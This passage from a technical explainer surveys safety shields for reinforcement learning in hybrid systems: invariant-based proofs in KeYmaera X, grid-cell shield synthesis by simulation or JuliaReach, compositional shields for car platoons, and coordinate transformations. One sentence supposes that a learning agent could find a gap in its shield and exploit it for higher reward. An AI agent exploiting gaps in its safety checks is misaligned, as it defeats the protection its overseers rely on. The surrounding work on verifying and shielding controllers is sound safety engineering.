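Neither kind of shield allowed a crash, as expected from the proof, because the simulators satisfied its assumptions. The rewards are therefore more informative, and the difference between the shields is clearest for the robot. With the fixed shield, it could never use what it learned about the bridge's position, while with the adaptive shield, it learned to walk along the river with its lamp on until it found the bridge.

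### What a person still has to do

In Feng and colleagues' framework, a compiler turns the designer's specification into a shield and a list of statements to prove. It also handles the statistics, which are easy to get wrong by hand. The designer still has to write the model, the controller's conditions, the invariant, and the rules for turning measurements into bounds.

KeYmaera X could prove 27 of the 32 statements from the case studies automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user could prove the rest in under an hour. These figures understate the human effort because they leave out the time spent inventing the invariants.

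The example of trains on unknown slopes is a better test of what the undecidable logic contributes than the braking example, which needs only decidable arithmetic once someone supplies the invariant. The slope is an unknown function of position, and the designer assumes only limits on its size and on how fast it changes. This model lies outside the class for which Feng and colleagues say that every proof obligation is decidable, but they still proved the shield safe.

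Other tools automate more of the designer's work. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) starts from a sketch of a controller with blanks where the conditions belong. For the car, the sketch would list the two actions and the equations of motion, and the algorithm would fill in how much distance the car needs before it may accelerate. The algorithm tries to make each condition as permissive as possible.

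Their later paper, *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025), covers games in which the environment also makes choices. It proves that a most permissive solution always exists, but the formulas describing it can be as hard to evaluate as the original game. The practical algorithm therefore looks for simpler conditions, which may be stricter. At each loop, it guesses an invariant and checks it.

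Someone must also choose the quantities to reason about. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this a major drawback of such methods, because an agent that learns from camera images doesn't receive positions and speeds as inputs.

### Dividing the space into cells

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) divide the space of positions and speeds into finitely many cells and solve a safety game on the cells, without using invariants. An action leads from one cell to another if it can take at least one state in the first to a state in the second. If the list of these transitions is complete, a shield for the cells is also a shield for the original system.

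The shield has to treat all states in a cell alike, so it can block actions that are safe in some of them. Suppose one cell covers distances from 55 to 60 m and speeds from 20 to 21 m/s. A car with 59 m left at 20 m/s could safely accelerate, but a car with 55 m left at almost 21 m/s could not, so the shield blocks acceleration for both.

Undecidability returns when the algorithm lists the transitions, because it must work out which cells the system can reach before the next decision. This is a reachability problem for a hybrid system, and Brorholt and colleagues note that it becomes undecidable with, for example, trigonometric functions in the equations. They therefore simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each cell and record where it ends up. The simulations can miss a transition, so the shield is not proved safe and may allow an unsafe action.

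A proved version is possible but much slower. The tool JuliaReach computes a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones, so its errors make the shield stricter rather than unsafe. The table compares the two methods on a task where the agent must hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing.

| Method | Cells | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 points per dimension | 900,000 | 2 minutes | tests found an unsafe run |
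| Simulation, 4 points per dimension | 900,000 | 2 minutes | no unsafe run in tests |
| Simulation, 4 points per dimension | 3.6 million | 19 minutes | no unsafe run in tests |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 3.6 million | 24.5 hours | starting state considered unsafe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 3.6 million | 41 hours | proved safe |

The tests used a million episodes with an agent that acted at random. If none was unsafe, we can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about five in a million episodes. But this figure applies only to that agent. A learning agent might find that a gap in the shield leads to higher rewards and use it far more often than the random agent would.

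*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the method for a wide range of models. The tool also samples random events, such as how much speed the ball loses in a bounce, so it can miss rare outcomes. The researchers found no unsafe run in 10,000 tests, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.05% per run.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) deals with this for finite models by building a separate shield for each agent. In a line of ten cars, nine agents each observe their own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Without further assumptions, no such shield exists for most of the cars, because a car can't prevent the one behind from hitting it. The method therefore computes each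 shield under the assumption that the car behind has a working shield too. In the paper's case studies, this cut the computation time from hours to seconds.

### When an attempt fails

A failed proof doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. Suppose a designer tries to prove the braking car safe with the invariant $x \le e$, which requires only that the car hasn't passed the line. The proof fails because a car 1 m from the line at 20 m/s satisfies this condition and will pass the line even if it brakes. The controller would never get the car into that situation, but the invariant doesn't rule it out. Adding the stopping distance to the invariant fixes the proof without any change to the controller. In harder cases, the designer may not know whether the controller is unsafe or they just haven't found the right invariant.

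The cell method doesn't give a general answer about whether a shield exists either. For a circuit that converts 10 volts to 15, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues found a shield on a coarse grid when they simulated two points per dimension. With three or four points, the simulations revealed more transitions, and the algorithm reported that no shield existed. On finer grids, it found a shield with two, three or four points.

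Sometimes the designer needs different coordinates instead of smaller cells. According to *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), in extreme cases no grid works in the original coordinates but a simple one works after a transformation. For the bouncing ball, *Uppaal Coshy* replaces height with total energy, which reduces the grid from 1.43 million cells to 1,300 and the computing time from 218 seconds to 5. The tool doesn't find such a transformation itself, so a person has to supply it, as with the invariant for a proof.
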